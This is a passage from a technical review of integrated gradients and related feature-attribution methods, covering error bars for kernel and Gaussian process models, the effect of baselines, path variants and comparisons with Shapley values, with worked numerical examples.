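Two other experiments checked the calculation. With house prices in New Taipei City and six features, rescaling the inputs left the scores unchanged, as affine scale invariance requires. With wine ratings and 11 chemical features, numerical integration approached the exact scores, and the trapezoid rule needed clearly fewer steps than the right Riemann sum. The paper also tests what it calls Simpson's rule, but the formula it prints is the trapezoid rule with twice as many steps. A further test on the wine data replaced the exact kernel with random sines and cosines. The distribution of the score for alcohol came closer to the exact one as frequencies were added, though individual random draws often remained biased.

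### Classifiers and other non-Gaussian outputs

Two years earlier, Seitz (2022), in *Gradient-Based Explanations for Gaussian Process Regression and Classification Models*, had obtained Gaussian scores more directly, by approximating each score with a Riemann sum. This is a weighted sum of slopes, so the approximate score of a Gaussian process is exactly Gaussian, and there is no double integral to solve. Seitz expected that integral to be "tedious at best and impossible at worst" and thought the Gaussian kernel would need numerical integration anyway, but the closed form for B_i later made numerical integration unnecessary for that kernel.

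Seitz focuses mainly on classification. A Gaussian process classifier has a latent function, which corresponds to the logit, and a link function that converts it into a probability. With yes-or-no outcomes, the posterior of the latent function is no longer exactly Gaussian, so Seitz uses a standard approximation that replaces it with a Gaussian process. Under this approximation, everything above still holds for scores of the latent function.

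It fails for scores of the probability. By the chain rule, the probability's slope is the latent slope times the derivative of the logistic function at the latent output. Both factors are random, and their product is not Gaussian. Suppose the latent function is w·x, the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and w has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. The latent score is then 3 ± 2. The probability score is 0.45 when w is at its mean, 0.23 when w is one standard deviation below, and 0.49 when w is one standard deviation above. The distribution is lopsided and its mean is 0.37, so inserting the average coefficient no longer gives the average score.

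Seitz gives up the full distribution and approximates only its mean. At each point of the path, the latent output and the latent slope are jointly Gaussian, so the expected slope for a given output is a straight-line function of that output. This leaves a single random variable, and a second-order Taylor expansion around its mean does the rest. Let the latent output have mean μ and variance v, let the latent slope have mean d, and let c be the covariance of the two divided by v. Writing S for the logistic function, the expected slope of the probability is then approximately

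S'(μ)·d + (v/2)·[S'''(μ)·d + 2c·S''(μ)].

(The 2022 preprint prints d + c in place of the d inside the brackets, but expanding the expression gives d alone.)

In the example with w, this approximation gives a mean score of 0.37, which is correct to two decimals. If the standard deviation of w is 2 instead of 1, it gives 0.13, but the true mean is 0.25. Seitz acknowledges that the expansion may be inadequate for complicated posteriors. The same method works for several classes if each class has its own latent function and these functions are independent.

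The experiments in the 2022 preprint are small. On a 13-variable data set of Boston house values, the number of rooms had the highest average score and the share of lower-status residents had the lowest. The variances were low, which Seitz attributes to the approximation's known tendency to understate uncertainty. The averages are hard to interpret. On standardised data with a zero baseline, a linear model's signed scores would average exactly zero for every feature, so the averages reflect only the model's curvature and interactions. On images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, the mean scores for four examples suggested that the classifier relies on whether the centre of the image is filled. The preprint gives no error bars for these images.

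Sampling recovers the full distribution of the scores but takes more computation. One draws many coefficient vectors, computes the scores for each, and examines their spread. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) does this for neural networks that recognise faults in electrical supply. It approximates the uncertainty about the weights by a Gaussian distribution, and each draw yields a prediction and an explanation. The explanation is the change in probability when one masks part of the signal, so it lies between -1 and 1, and its average over the draws is sure to converge. Gradients are not bounded in this way, and the paper notes that one would have to assume convergence or cut off extreme values.

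### What the error bars leave out

ΦΣΦᵀ covers only the uncertainty about the coefficients, with the kernel's width, the noise variance and the penalty held fixed. Those settings are themselves estimated from the data or chosen by the modeller, and their uncertainty can be included by repeating the calculation for several settings and combining the results. If two equally plausible widths give scores of 4 ± 0.5 and 6 ± 0.5, the combined score is 5 with a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1) = 1.12. Most of the variance, 1 out of 1.25, comes from the uncertainty about the width, which the original error bars leave out.

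Unlike the coefficients, the baseline is usually a choice, with no true value to be uncertain about. Changing the baseline changes Φ, and therefore the scores and their error bars.

Quadrature errors are also deterministic. They replace Φ with an approximate matrix, which distorts both the scores and their error bars. With ten steps of the right Riemann sum, the first score in the small model is 5.47 ± 0.72 instead of 5 ± 0.63. This error shrinks with more steps but not with more training data.

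Some recent methods report a different kind of uncertainty. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) explains a fixed model by fitting a simple Bayesian model to its outputs for altered copies of the input. Its method, EAGLE, chooses the most informative copies, and on two data sets about credit and income it produced narrower 90% intervals than two earlier methods. These intervals reflect how well the simple model has been estimated, so more queries narrow them even if the coefficients of the model being explained remain highly uncertain.

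*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) compares methods, including integrated gradients, for dividing a model's uncertainty about its prediction among the features. A feature can have a large share of that uncertainty and a precisely estimated score for the prediction, or the reverse.

### Standard errors for attributions of fit

One can also divide a model's predictive performance among its features, rather than dividing a prediction. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) uses Shapley values to do this for credit-scoring and other models. Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, uses a path integral like the one in integrated gradients and derives standard errors.

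For regression, Hentschel measures fit by how much the model reduces the mean squared error below that of always predicting the average. Suppose the prediction ŷ is a sum of components ŷ_j, one per feature, and subtract the average from every variable. The contribution of feature j to the fit is then

C_j = 2·Cov(y, ŷ_j) - Cov(ŷ, ŷ_j),

and the contributions add up to the total reduction. Integrated gradients gives the same result if one treats the fit as a function of the components and scales them all up together from zero.

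In an example with four observations, x1 = (-1, -1, 1, 1), x2 = (-1, 1, -1, 1), the outcomes are y = 2·x1 + x2 and the fitted model is ŷ = 1.5·x1 + 2·x2. Feature 1 contributes 3.75 to the fit. Feature 2 contributes nothing, although it moves every prediction by 2, because its coefficient is twice as large as it should be and the predictions overshoot by as much as they would fall short without the feature. With coefficient β, feature 2 contributes 2β - β², which is 1 at β = 1, 0 at β = 2 and -3 at β = 3.

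The covariance formula doesn't apply here because the contribution is quadratic in β. If β is uncertain with variance v, the average contribution is lower by v than the contribution at the average β. Hentschel instead holds the coefficients fixed and estimates how much the result would change with different observations. Each C_j is the average of the terms c_ij over N observations, so its standard error is the standard deviation of these terms divided by √N. In the example, the four terms for feature 2 are 5, -5, -5 and 5, which gives a standard error of 2.5. With 400 observations in the same pattern, it would be 0.25.

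SHAP and SAGE also report a spread, but Hentschel points out that it comes from sampling feature combinations or background data. More computing time shrinks that spread, whereas his standard errors shrink only with more evaluation data. His standard errors also leave out the uncertainty that ΦΣΦᵀ measures, which is how much the contributions would vary if the coefficients were re-estimated on new training data.

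## How much do the scores depend on the baseline?

A baseline turns the question "why did the model give this output?" into "why did it give this output rather than the output at z?" A different baseline asks a different question, and the scores usually change with it. In the small model, keep the input at (2, 3) and move the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output at the new baseline is 1 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the gap falls from 8 to 7.5. The path is now (1 + t, 1 + 2t), and the slopes along it are

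- for x1: 1 + 0.5·(1 + 2t)², which averages 3.17;
- for x2: -1 + (1 + t)·(1 + 2t) = 3t + 2t², which averages 2.17.

The features move 1 and 2 units, so the scores are 3.17 and 4.33. With the old baseline they were 5 and 3. The second feature now has the higher score, although the sum of the scores has changed by only 0.5.

| Baseline | Gap | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
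| (0, 0) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 7.5 | 3.17 | 4.33 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 11 | 11 | 0 |

In the last two rows, one feature has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so the formula gives it a score of zero. A zero score can therefore mean that the model ignores the feature, that the feature's effects along the path cancel, or that its value is the same in the baseline and the input.

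In an additive model, feature i's score is h_i(x_i) - h_i(z_i), so changing the baseline z shifts the score by the same amount for every input x. The differences in a feature's score between inputs therefore stay the same. In a model with interactions, the shift can depend on the input. For example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lowers feature 1's score by 1.83 at the input (2, 3) but by 0.83 at (2, 0).

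### What the common baselines ask

| Baseline | The scores explain why the output differs from... | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | the output when every measurement is zero | zero may be an extreme or impossible value |
| The mean input | the output for a case that is average in every feature | no such case may exist |
| Another real case | the output for that case | the answer depends on which case one picks |
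| Random draws, averaged | the average output over a population | opposite effects can cancel |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example of the problem with an all-zero baseline. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's blood sugar is 0, which would be fatal. Blood sugar still gets a score of 0, because its value equals the baseline.

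Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero baseline for images. They argue that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, for which zero is the implicit reference. They also point out that an object detector still returns boxes and class scores for a completely black image. The attribution scores explain the difference from those outputs, so a user would be wrong to read them as explaining the difference from "nothing detected".

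The mean input has a different weakness, which is that it may never occur as a real state. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that this is common when there are many variables, and that such a baseline may be unsuitable for a trained model. The paper also tests the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solutions circle around two lobes. With the mean state as the baseline, all three variables had little importance near the centre. We would expect this from the formula, because states there are close to the baseline.

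### Demonstrations and measurements

A feature scores zero when it equals its baseline value, so in a photograph, a baseline of one constant colour gives a zero score to every pixel of that colour. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this with Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale scored zero. To avoid this, they consider a baseline that sets each pixel to the permitted value furthest from its actual one. Every pixel then differs from its baseline value, but the baseline contains a lot of information about the image and no longer represents its absence.

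Changing the scoring rule can also allow a feature to receive a nonzero score when its value equals its baseline value. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, keep the straight path but split each small change in the output among the features, using weights that depend on the squared slopes. The weights sum to 1, so the scores still add up to the gap. But the weights are never zero, so features the model doesn't use also receive scores. For example, if the model is h(x) = x1 and the temperature setting is 3, the value they found effective for several image networks, the unused feature x2 receives 42% of the gap. The scores are also no longer linear in the model.

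The best baseline is hard to identify because nobody knows the correct scores for a photograph. Sturmfels and colleagues removed the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 correctly classified images and recorded how quickly the output fell. Baselines drawn from the training images or from uniform noise beat most of the others. A blurred copy of the image did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring them, but that test may favour the blurred baseline simply because both use blurring to represent missing pixels.

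Judging the maps by eye is no more reliable. Another experiment used images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encoded the correct answer. The network relied on the corner, so a good map had to highlight it. An edge detector produced a map that looked more sensible but was wrong. The corner was black for the digit 0, so a black baseline would have given the corner a score of zero for that digit.

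Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the baseline's effect in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, testing three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. Their measure, DiffID, is higher when restoring a map's top pixels raises the output quickly and removing them lowers it quickly. They compared ordinary integrated gradients with the guided version described earlier and with their own spectral version, which restores the largest patterns in the image first and the fine detail last.

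| Baseline | Ordinary | Guided | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean image | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

The ordinary method scored almost twice as high with the blurred copy as with zeros. The baseline also changed the ranking of the methods: the guided version came first with the mean image and last with the blurred copy. With only one baseline, a benchmark can't show whether a method scores well because it is better or because it suits that baseline.

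The baseline sometimes has little effect. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) reports that performance depended only weakly on the baseline for text classifiers. The study chose a baseline of zeros, partly because the classifier's output was lowest there, so the scores add up to nearly the whole output for the text. But *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) shows a small artificial problem with three features in which two baselines produce scores with different signs for the same input. The paper attributes the difference to the separate parts of the decision boundary that influence the slopes.

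### Averaging over a background sample

For a background sample z^(1), ..., z^(N), usually drawn from the training data, the expected gradients score introduced earlier is

EG_i(h) = (1/N)·[IG_i(h; z^(1)) + ... + IG_i(h; z^(N))],

where IG_i(h; z) is feature i's score with baseline z. Completeness holds for each baseline, so the averaged scores sum to h(x) minus the average output over the sample. A feature now scores zero automatically only if it equals its value in every background input.

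If the sample is fixed, the scores remain linear in the coefficients. For each background input, the scores of h = α_1·b_1 + ... + α_m·b_m are Φ^(n)α, where Φ^(n) is the attribution matrix for baseline z^(n). The coefficients are the same for every baseline, so they come out of the average:

EG = (1/N)·[Φ^(1)α + ... + Φ^(N)α] = Φ̄α, where Φ̄ = (1/N)·[Φ^(1) + ... + Φ^(N)].

The range formula and the error bars therefore apply unchanged, with Φ̄ in place of Φ.

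For the small model with the background inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the average matrix is

| | x1 | x2 | x1·x2² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 5.17 |
| Feature 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 12.33 |

With w = (1, -1, 0.5), the first score is 4.08, the average of 5 and 3.17, and the second is 3.67, the average of 3 and 4.33. Using the average input (0.5, 0.5) as a single baseline gives 4.19 and 3.75. The results differ because the scores are not linear in the baseline.

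Averaging also changes what a small score means, because positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose a model's output rises with age and a patient is of average age for the sample. Her age raises the output relative to younger people and lowers it relative to older ones, so the average score for age may be near zero even if age matters a great deal in each comparison.

Many implementations draw a baseline and a point on its path at random, compute the gradient at that point, and average over many draws. Sturmfels and colleagues found that the scores then need more samples to add up to the right total than they do with one baseline. Using new draws for each explanation also adds noise. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measured how much scores change under small changes to the input, for neural networks that predict bike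 rentals, house prices and wine quality. Expected gradients scored 38, 28 and 19, and integrated gradients from the mean input scored 6, 14 and 5, where lower is more stable. Reusing the same draws would remove any part of this instability that comes from sampling, and it is also necessary for the scores to be linear across models.

The average can give baselines different weights. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) uses baselines from a library that includes black, white and randomly generated images, and weights each by a fitness score. The weighted average is linear in the model only if the fitness scores don't depend on the model.

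### Baselines with a neutral prediction

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, chooses baselines by their outputs. He asks why the model predicts h(x) rather than a neutral value h0, the best prediction for someone who knows nothing about the case. In regression, h0 is the average outcome. For a classifier, it is the logits that correspond to the overall class frequencies.

Many different inputs usually produce the neutral prediction. Canonical Integrated Gradients (CIG) averages over them in proportion to how common they are in the data:

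CIG_i(x) = E[ IG_i(h; Z) | h(Z) = h0 ],

where Z is a random input from the data and E[ · | h(Z) = h0 ] is the average over those with a neutral prediction. The scores sum to h(x) - h0. Since few observed inputs have exactly this prediction, Hentschel weights each training input by how close its prediction comes to h0, and then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction equals h0.

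The mean input will not do as a neutral baseline, because in a non-linear model the output at the average input generally differs from the average output. Hentschel's synthetic example is

h(x) = (x1 - 1)² + x2,

with two independent features that each follow a standard normal distribution. The squared term averages 2 and x2 averages 0, so h0 = 2. At the mean input (0, 0), the output is only 1. For the input (3, 0), with an output of 4, the three methods give the following scores:

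| Baseline | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All inputs (expected gradients) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral inputs (CIG) | 2.44 | -0.44 | 2 |

With the mean input as the baseline, the scores add up to the wrong total. Expected gradients and CIG give the same total but divide it differently, because the neutral inputs are not typical of the data. Among the neutral inputs, x2 averages 0.44 and the squared term averages 1.56. The model is additive, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of reference population, not from interactions.

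In this example, expected gradients needs 3.83 times as many random baselines as CIG to reach the same precision, because neutral inputs resemble one another more than inputs in general do. CIG therefore saves computing time, but that is not a reason to prefer a comparison with neutral inputs to a comparison with inputs in general.

Hentschel then trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, with 98.1% accuracy on 540 test images. Averaged over those images, the pixel importances from CIG had a correlation of 0.989 with those from expected gradients and 0.990 with those from the mean-image baseline, but only 0.754 with those from a black baseline. Agreement was lower on individual images, where the most important pixel under CIG was also the most important under expected gradients for 55% of images and under the mean-image baseline for 59%.

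The third test used house sales in Ames, Iowa. Its neural network was nearly linear, and the average feature importances from CIG and expected gradients had a correlation of 0.996. Even so, CIG and the other baselines disagreed on the most important feature for 17 to 20% of houses. Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with CIG and 18.7 seconds with expected gradients, because CIG needed 123 baselines instead of 1,000. On this evidence, realistic baselines give similar overall rankings, but they aren't interchangeable for explaining a single prediction.

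When a model is linear in its coefficients, expected gradients gives scores that are also linear in them, but CIG does not. CIG's weights depend on the model's predictions, so they change with the coefficients. Suppose h0 = 0.5 in the small model. The input (1, 1) is exactly neutral when w3 = 0.5, but if w3 rises to 1, the output there becomes 1 and the input gets less weight. Because the scores are not linear, the range formula for models that fit equally well does not apply. Computing the weights from one model and keeping them for all the others restores linearity, but the baselines are then guaranteed to be neutral only for the first model.

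### The straight path can leave the data

Even if the baseline and the input are both real cases, the points between them may not be. The midpoint between two photographs, for example, looks like a double exposure. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such images generally don't belong to the training distribution, so the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has tested.

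Kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel shows how large the effect can be. In one example, two features move equally far, and a reference point lies one kernel width σ from the path but many widths from both ends. The point has almost zero similarity to the baseline and the input, so it contributes almost nothing to the gap. By the closed form given earlier, it still adds 0.76 times its coefficient to one feature's score and subtracts the same amount from the other's. Where the path crosses a region with no reference points, the model's output falls towards zero, and its slopes there reflect the shape of the kernel more than any data.

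Murphy and Shrestha call such effects shadows. They moved a bump in a two-feature function around a circle and recorded the scores at a fixed input far from the bump. The integrated gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input.

Their alternative, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the path with a probability distribution over inputs, and divides up the change in the model's average output. The distribution starts out broad and gradually narrows around the input. In the small model, let both features start with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the means rise to 2 and 3 while the variances fall to 0, all at constant speed. If the features are independent with means m1 and m2 and the second has variance v2, the average output is

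m1 - m2 + 0.5·m1·(m2² + v2).

Feature 1 is responsible for the changes in m1, and feature 2 is responsible for the changes in m2 and v2. Integrating along the path gives scores of 5.5 and 2.5, compared with 5 and 3 on the straight line from (0, 0).

In practice, the final distribution for images keeps some spread, so the scores add up to the change in the average output, which isn't exactly the gap. With a final standard deviation of 0.25, the total in this example would be 8.06 instead of 8. The scores are linear in the model as long as the distributions don't depend on it. One version of Reveal-IG breaks this condition because it uses the network's output to set the final spread.

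On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Murphy and Shrestha tested how well the scores of random groups of pixels predict the change in output when those pixels are removed. The result was 0.080 for Reveal-IG and 0.020 for ordinary integrated gradients. This measure is normally a correlation, so even 0.080 is low. Reveal-IG took about seven times as long on images and up to 1,000 times as long on tabular data. It treats features as independent, so its distributions contain unrealistic inputs too. It also weakens the shadows without removing them.

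Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, stay on the straight line but draw the baseline at random from the points along it. A slope at position t then counts only if the baseline lies before t. With uniform draws this happens with probability t, so the score is

(x_i - z_i) · ∫₀¹ t·∂_i h(z + t·(x - z)) dt.

The method gives little weight to slopes near the original baseline and takes no more computation than ordinary integrated gradients. It satisfies linearity, dummy and symmetry, but not ordinary completeness. In the small model, the scores are 3.25 and 3. Their sum, 6.25, is the output at the input, 8, minus the average output along the path, 1.75.

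Kamalov and colleagues prove that if the slopes contain independent random noise, path sampling cuts the variance of the scores to a third. But it can also shrink the scores. In a model that is linear in its features, the slopes are constant, so every score is halved. The standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise grows by about 15% relative to the score. The method also departs from the standard rule for linear models, since the features of x1 - x2 at (2, 3) score 1 and -1.5 instead of 2 and -3. Path sampling reduces relative noise only when the slopes are larger near the input than near the baseline.

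### Comparing two individuals

If the question is why one person received a higher prediction than another, the second person is the baseline. That person is a real case with a real prediction, and the gap between the two predictions is exactly the difference in question. The COMPAS analysis used its two defendants this way. Swapping the two people only reverses the signs of the scores, because the path is the same line in the other direction. To explain why a lender rejected an application when it accepts others, Hentschel suggests using the accepted applications as the background sample.

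Scoring two people against a common baseline and subtracting is equivalent to comparing them directly when the model is additive, but not when it has interactions. In the small model, the inputs (2, 3) and (1, 1) have scores of (5, 3) and (1.17, -0.67) against the baseline (0, 0), so the differences are 3.83 and 3.67. The direct comparison gave 3.17 and 4.33. Both pairs sum to 7.5, but they rank the features in opposite orders. Subtracting follows a path from (1, 1) back to (0, 0) and then out to (2, 3), so the result also depends on how the model behaves around (0, 0), which is not one of the inputs being compared.

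## Would Shapley values be a better choice for these models?

A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output when the features switch one at a time, in random order, from their baseline values to their input values. Like integrated gradients, Shapley values divide the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the input among the features. They use only inputs in which each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley because other versions average over data instead of using a baseline.

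Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their input values and the rest have their baseline values. With d features, the score of feature i is

the sum over all sets S without i of [s!·(d - s - 1)!/d!] · [v(S with i added) - v(S)],

where s is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The small model has only two orders, which give the scores (2, 6) and (11, -3) found earlier for the paths that move one feature at a time. Both pairs add up to the gap of 8, so their averages, 6.5 and 1.5, do too. Integrated gradients gives 5 and 3.

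### The attribution matrix works for Shapley values too

Each output v(S) is linear in the model's coefficients, and the Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of such outputs. The scores are therefore again a matrix times the coefficient vector. For the small model the columns are (2, 0) for x1, (0, 3) for x2 and (9, 9) for x1·x2², and the formulas for error bars and for models that fit equally well apply unchanged. With the tolerance used earlier for the small model (ε = 0.04 and A = I), the ranges are as follows:

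| Quantity | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Score of feature 1 | 5 ± 1.26 | 6.5 ± 1.84 |
| Score of feature 2 | 3 ± 2.47 | 1.5 ± 1.90 |
| Feature 1 minus feature 2 | 2 ± 1.4 | 5 ± 0.72 |
| Gap | 8 ± 3.67 | 8 ± 3.67 |

Integrated gradients gives feature 2 a positive score in every model of the set, but its Shapley value ranges from -0.40 to 3.40, so its sign depends on the model. Feature 1's lead over feature 2 is larger under the Shapley value and varies less across the models, because splitting the product evenly between the two features removes w3 from the difference in their scores. The same data and models therefore support different conclusions depending on the attribution method.

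### When the two methods agree

The Shapley value is itself integrated gradients, applied to a simplified model. Give each feature a switch that runs from 0 (baseline value) to 1 (input value), and interpolate between the outputs at the on-off combinations. For the small model, the function

2·s1 - 3·s2 + 9·s1·s2

reproduces all four outputs. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) splits the last term evenly and returns 6.5 and 1.5. The mathematician Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that this works for any number of features.

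The two methods therefore agree if the model is already an interpolation of this kind, that is, if no feature has a power above 1 in any term. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves this for products of distinct features such as x1·x2·x3. With a zero baseline, both methods split such a product equally. With other baselines, the shares can be unequal but are still the same for both methods. For example, when x1·x2 moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3), both give 2 to x1 and 3 to x2. The methods also agree on differentiable additive models, even nonlinear ones, and on sums of additive models and products of distinct features.

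### When they differ

For the small model, Feng and colleagues give formulas for both methods with any baseline. Subtracting one from the other leaves a short expression for how much more the Shapley value gives to feature 1:

w3·(x1 - z1)·(x2 - z2)²/6.

At the usual input and baseline this is 0.5 · 2 · 9/6 = 1.5, the difference between 6.5 and 5. If both features move only half as far, it falls to an eighth of that. So for a smooth model, the two methods can give nearly identical scores when the baseline is close to the input and very different scores when it is distant.

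Thresholds also make the two methods give different scores. The loan model from the discussion of ReLU networks has an approval score of ReLU(3 - 1.7·age + income). The baseline is a 20-year-old who earns 30, and the input is a 30-year-old who earns 50. If age changes first, the score stays at 0, and the change in income then raises it by 2. If income changes first, the score rises by 19, and the change in age then lowers it by 17. The Shapley values are -8.5 for age and 10.5 for income, while integrated gradients gives -11.33 and 13.33.

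For min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and positive inputs, as noted earlier, integrated gradients gives the whole output to the smaller feature, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. (For the input (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print Shapley values of 2.5 and -1.5, but both should be 0.5. The printed values would require an output of 4 when only x1 has switched, and min(5, 0) is 0.)

The minimum also shows a weakness of integrated gradients. If x2 stays at 2 and x1 rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 1 to 2, but the first feature's integrated gradients score falls from 1 to 0 because x2 is now the smaller one. Its Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 1. The demand monotonicity axiom rules out such a fall. It requires that if the output never falls when a feature increases, a higher value of that feature must not lower its score. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the Shapley value is the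 only method that satisfies this axiom together with linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and minor technical conditions. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients is the only method that qualifies.

We can also move gradually from Shapley values to integrated gradients by dividing each feature's movement into m equal steps and computing Shapley values for the steps, as if each were a separate feature. For x1·x2² at (2, 3), the first feature's steps have a total score of 6 + 3/m. This is 9 with one step, 7.5 with two and 6.3 with ten, and it approaches the integrated gradients score of 6 as m grows.

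### How large are the differences in fitted models?

Feng and colleagues tested this on simulated tabular data. They generated 10,000 examples with features spread evenly between -1 and 2, added noise with a variance of 0.25, and fitted ReLU networks. They then computed both sets of scores for 100 random inputs, using the midpoint of the range as the baseline.

Their first function was additive, with five features. The two methods agree exactly on the true function, so any difference must come from the fitted network, which is not perfectly additive. The differences were small, and smallest for the fourth and fifth features. The second function had eight features and several interactions:

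x1 + ... + x8 + x1·x2 + 0.5·x3·x4² + 2·max(x5, x6) + 1.5·|x7 + x8|.

Here the methods give different scores even for the true function, except on x1 and x2. Fitting a network added some difference on x1 but did not substantially increase the differences on the other features examined. The paper concludes that the differences are "not excessively big" and that users can choose whichever method is more convenient.

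However, the design favours agreement because the baseline is at the midpoint. No feature can be more than 1.5 from it, so the two scores for x3 differ by at most 0.28 in the true function. With a baseline in a corner of the range, the distances could reach 3 and the difference 2.25. The results are given as histograms of the differences, with no count of how often the ranking of the features changed.

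### The cost of exact Shapley values

In general, an exact Shapley calculation for d features needs the model's output for all 2^d combinations of baseline and input values, which is about a million outputs for 20 features and a billion for 30. Integrated gradients needs one gradient per quadrature point, and each gradient contains the slope for every feature. The number of points depends on how smoothly the slopes vary along the path, not directly on d.

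*Partial Order in Chaos* chose integrated gradients for kernel ridge regression because the exponential complexity of Shapley values "has not yet been solved for kernel methods". That argument was weaker for its own experiment, because the COMPAS models had only seven features. Exact Shapley values with a single baseline would have needed 2^7 = 128 outputs, fewer than the 1,000 quadrature steps the study used. The amount of computation would have mattered with 30 features.

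Sampling only some of the combinations takes less computation but can be inaccurate. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) measured the error, summing the relative errors of all the features, for support vector regression, which is also a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels. With 10 features, 200 sampled combinations gave a total error of about 0.005. With 50 features, 200 combinations gave a total error above 9, and reducing it to near 0.05 took 100,000. The estimates are still linear in the coefficients if one reuses the same sampled combinations for every model.

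### Exact methods for the Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per feature, exp(-(x_j - r_j)²/(2σ²)). The 2025 algorithm, PKeX-Shapley, uses this product form to avoid listing every combination of features. The Shapley weight of a combination depends only on how many features it contains, so one can first add up the products of each size. For three factors a, b and c, the sums are 1, a + b + c, ab + ac + bc and abc. These are the coefficients of the polynomial (1 + as)(1 + bs)(1 + cs), so a computer can find them by multiplying in one factor at a time. By reusing partial products, PKeX-Shapley computes all d scores in time proportional to d²·n, where n is the number of training points.

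The algorithm is exact, but it computes a different quantity. It removes a feature by setting its factor to 1, so it has no baseline. A Gaussian factor equals 1 only when the feature matches the reference point, so this treats the absent feature as if it matched every reference point at once, which no real input does. The scores add up to the prediction minus the sum of the coefficients. In the earlier example with coefficients -2 and 6, that is h(x) - 4, and 4 is not the prediction for any particular case. Mohammadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the user needs no background data, but the scores don't explain why two people's predictions differ.

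A later algorithm handles a baseline. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, turn the sum over combinations into an integral. For one reference point, let u_j be feature j's factor at the input and b_j its factor at the baseline. The entry of the Shapley matrix for feature i is then

(u_i - b_i) · ∫₀¹ [product over all j ≠ i of (1 - t)·b_j + t·u_j] dt.

To see why, suppose that each of the other features switches on independently with probability t. The product inside the integral is then the expected product of their factors, and averaging over t gives exactly the Shapley weights. Integrated gradients interpolates linearly between feature values, while this formula interpolates linearly between similarity factors.

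The integrand is a polynomial of degree d - 1 in t, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature with d/2 points, rounded up, gives the exact integral. Four points are enough for seven features. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of reference points times d².

For the reference point (2, 0) with σ = 2, and the usual input and baseline, the three methods give these entries (rounded to three decimals):

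| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.325 | -0.607 | -0.282 |
| Shapley value with baseline (0, 0) | 0.261 | -0.542 | -0.282 |
| PKeX-Shapley (factors set to 1) | 0 | -0.675 | -0.675 |

Feature 1 scores zero in the last row because its input value, 2, equals the reference point's value. The method doesn't account for the move from 0 to 2.

Users who accept a small error can use far fewer points. The 2026 algorithm calculates in advance how many points will keep the error, excluding rounding, below a chosen limit. For kernel ridge models with 50 to 1,000 features, four or five points guaranteed an error below one millionth. In a test that set the factors of absent features to 1, the algorithm took 0.055 seconds per input with 1,000 features, compared with 79.4 seconds for PKeX-Shapley on the same processor. The required number of points can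 depend on the coefficients, but using the same number for every model in a comparison keeps the scores exactly linear.

For Gaussian kernels, the amount of computation is no longer a reason to avoid Shapley values. The cubic polynomial kernel, also used for COMPAS, isn't a product of one factor per feature, but with seven features the fitted model expands into 120 terms. Each term involves at most three features, so its Shapley values need at most eight outputs. Integrated gradients still takes less computation for both kernels because it has closed forms, but the difference hardly matters with seven features.

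### Binary and categorical features

The input in the COMPAS comparison was a 22-year-old African-American man with no prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour. The baseline was a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences, charged with a felony. The midpoint of the straight line between them is a 38-year-old with 1.5 prior offences whose race and charge are each halfway between two categories.

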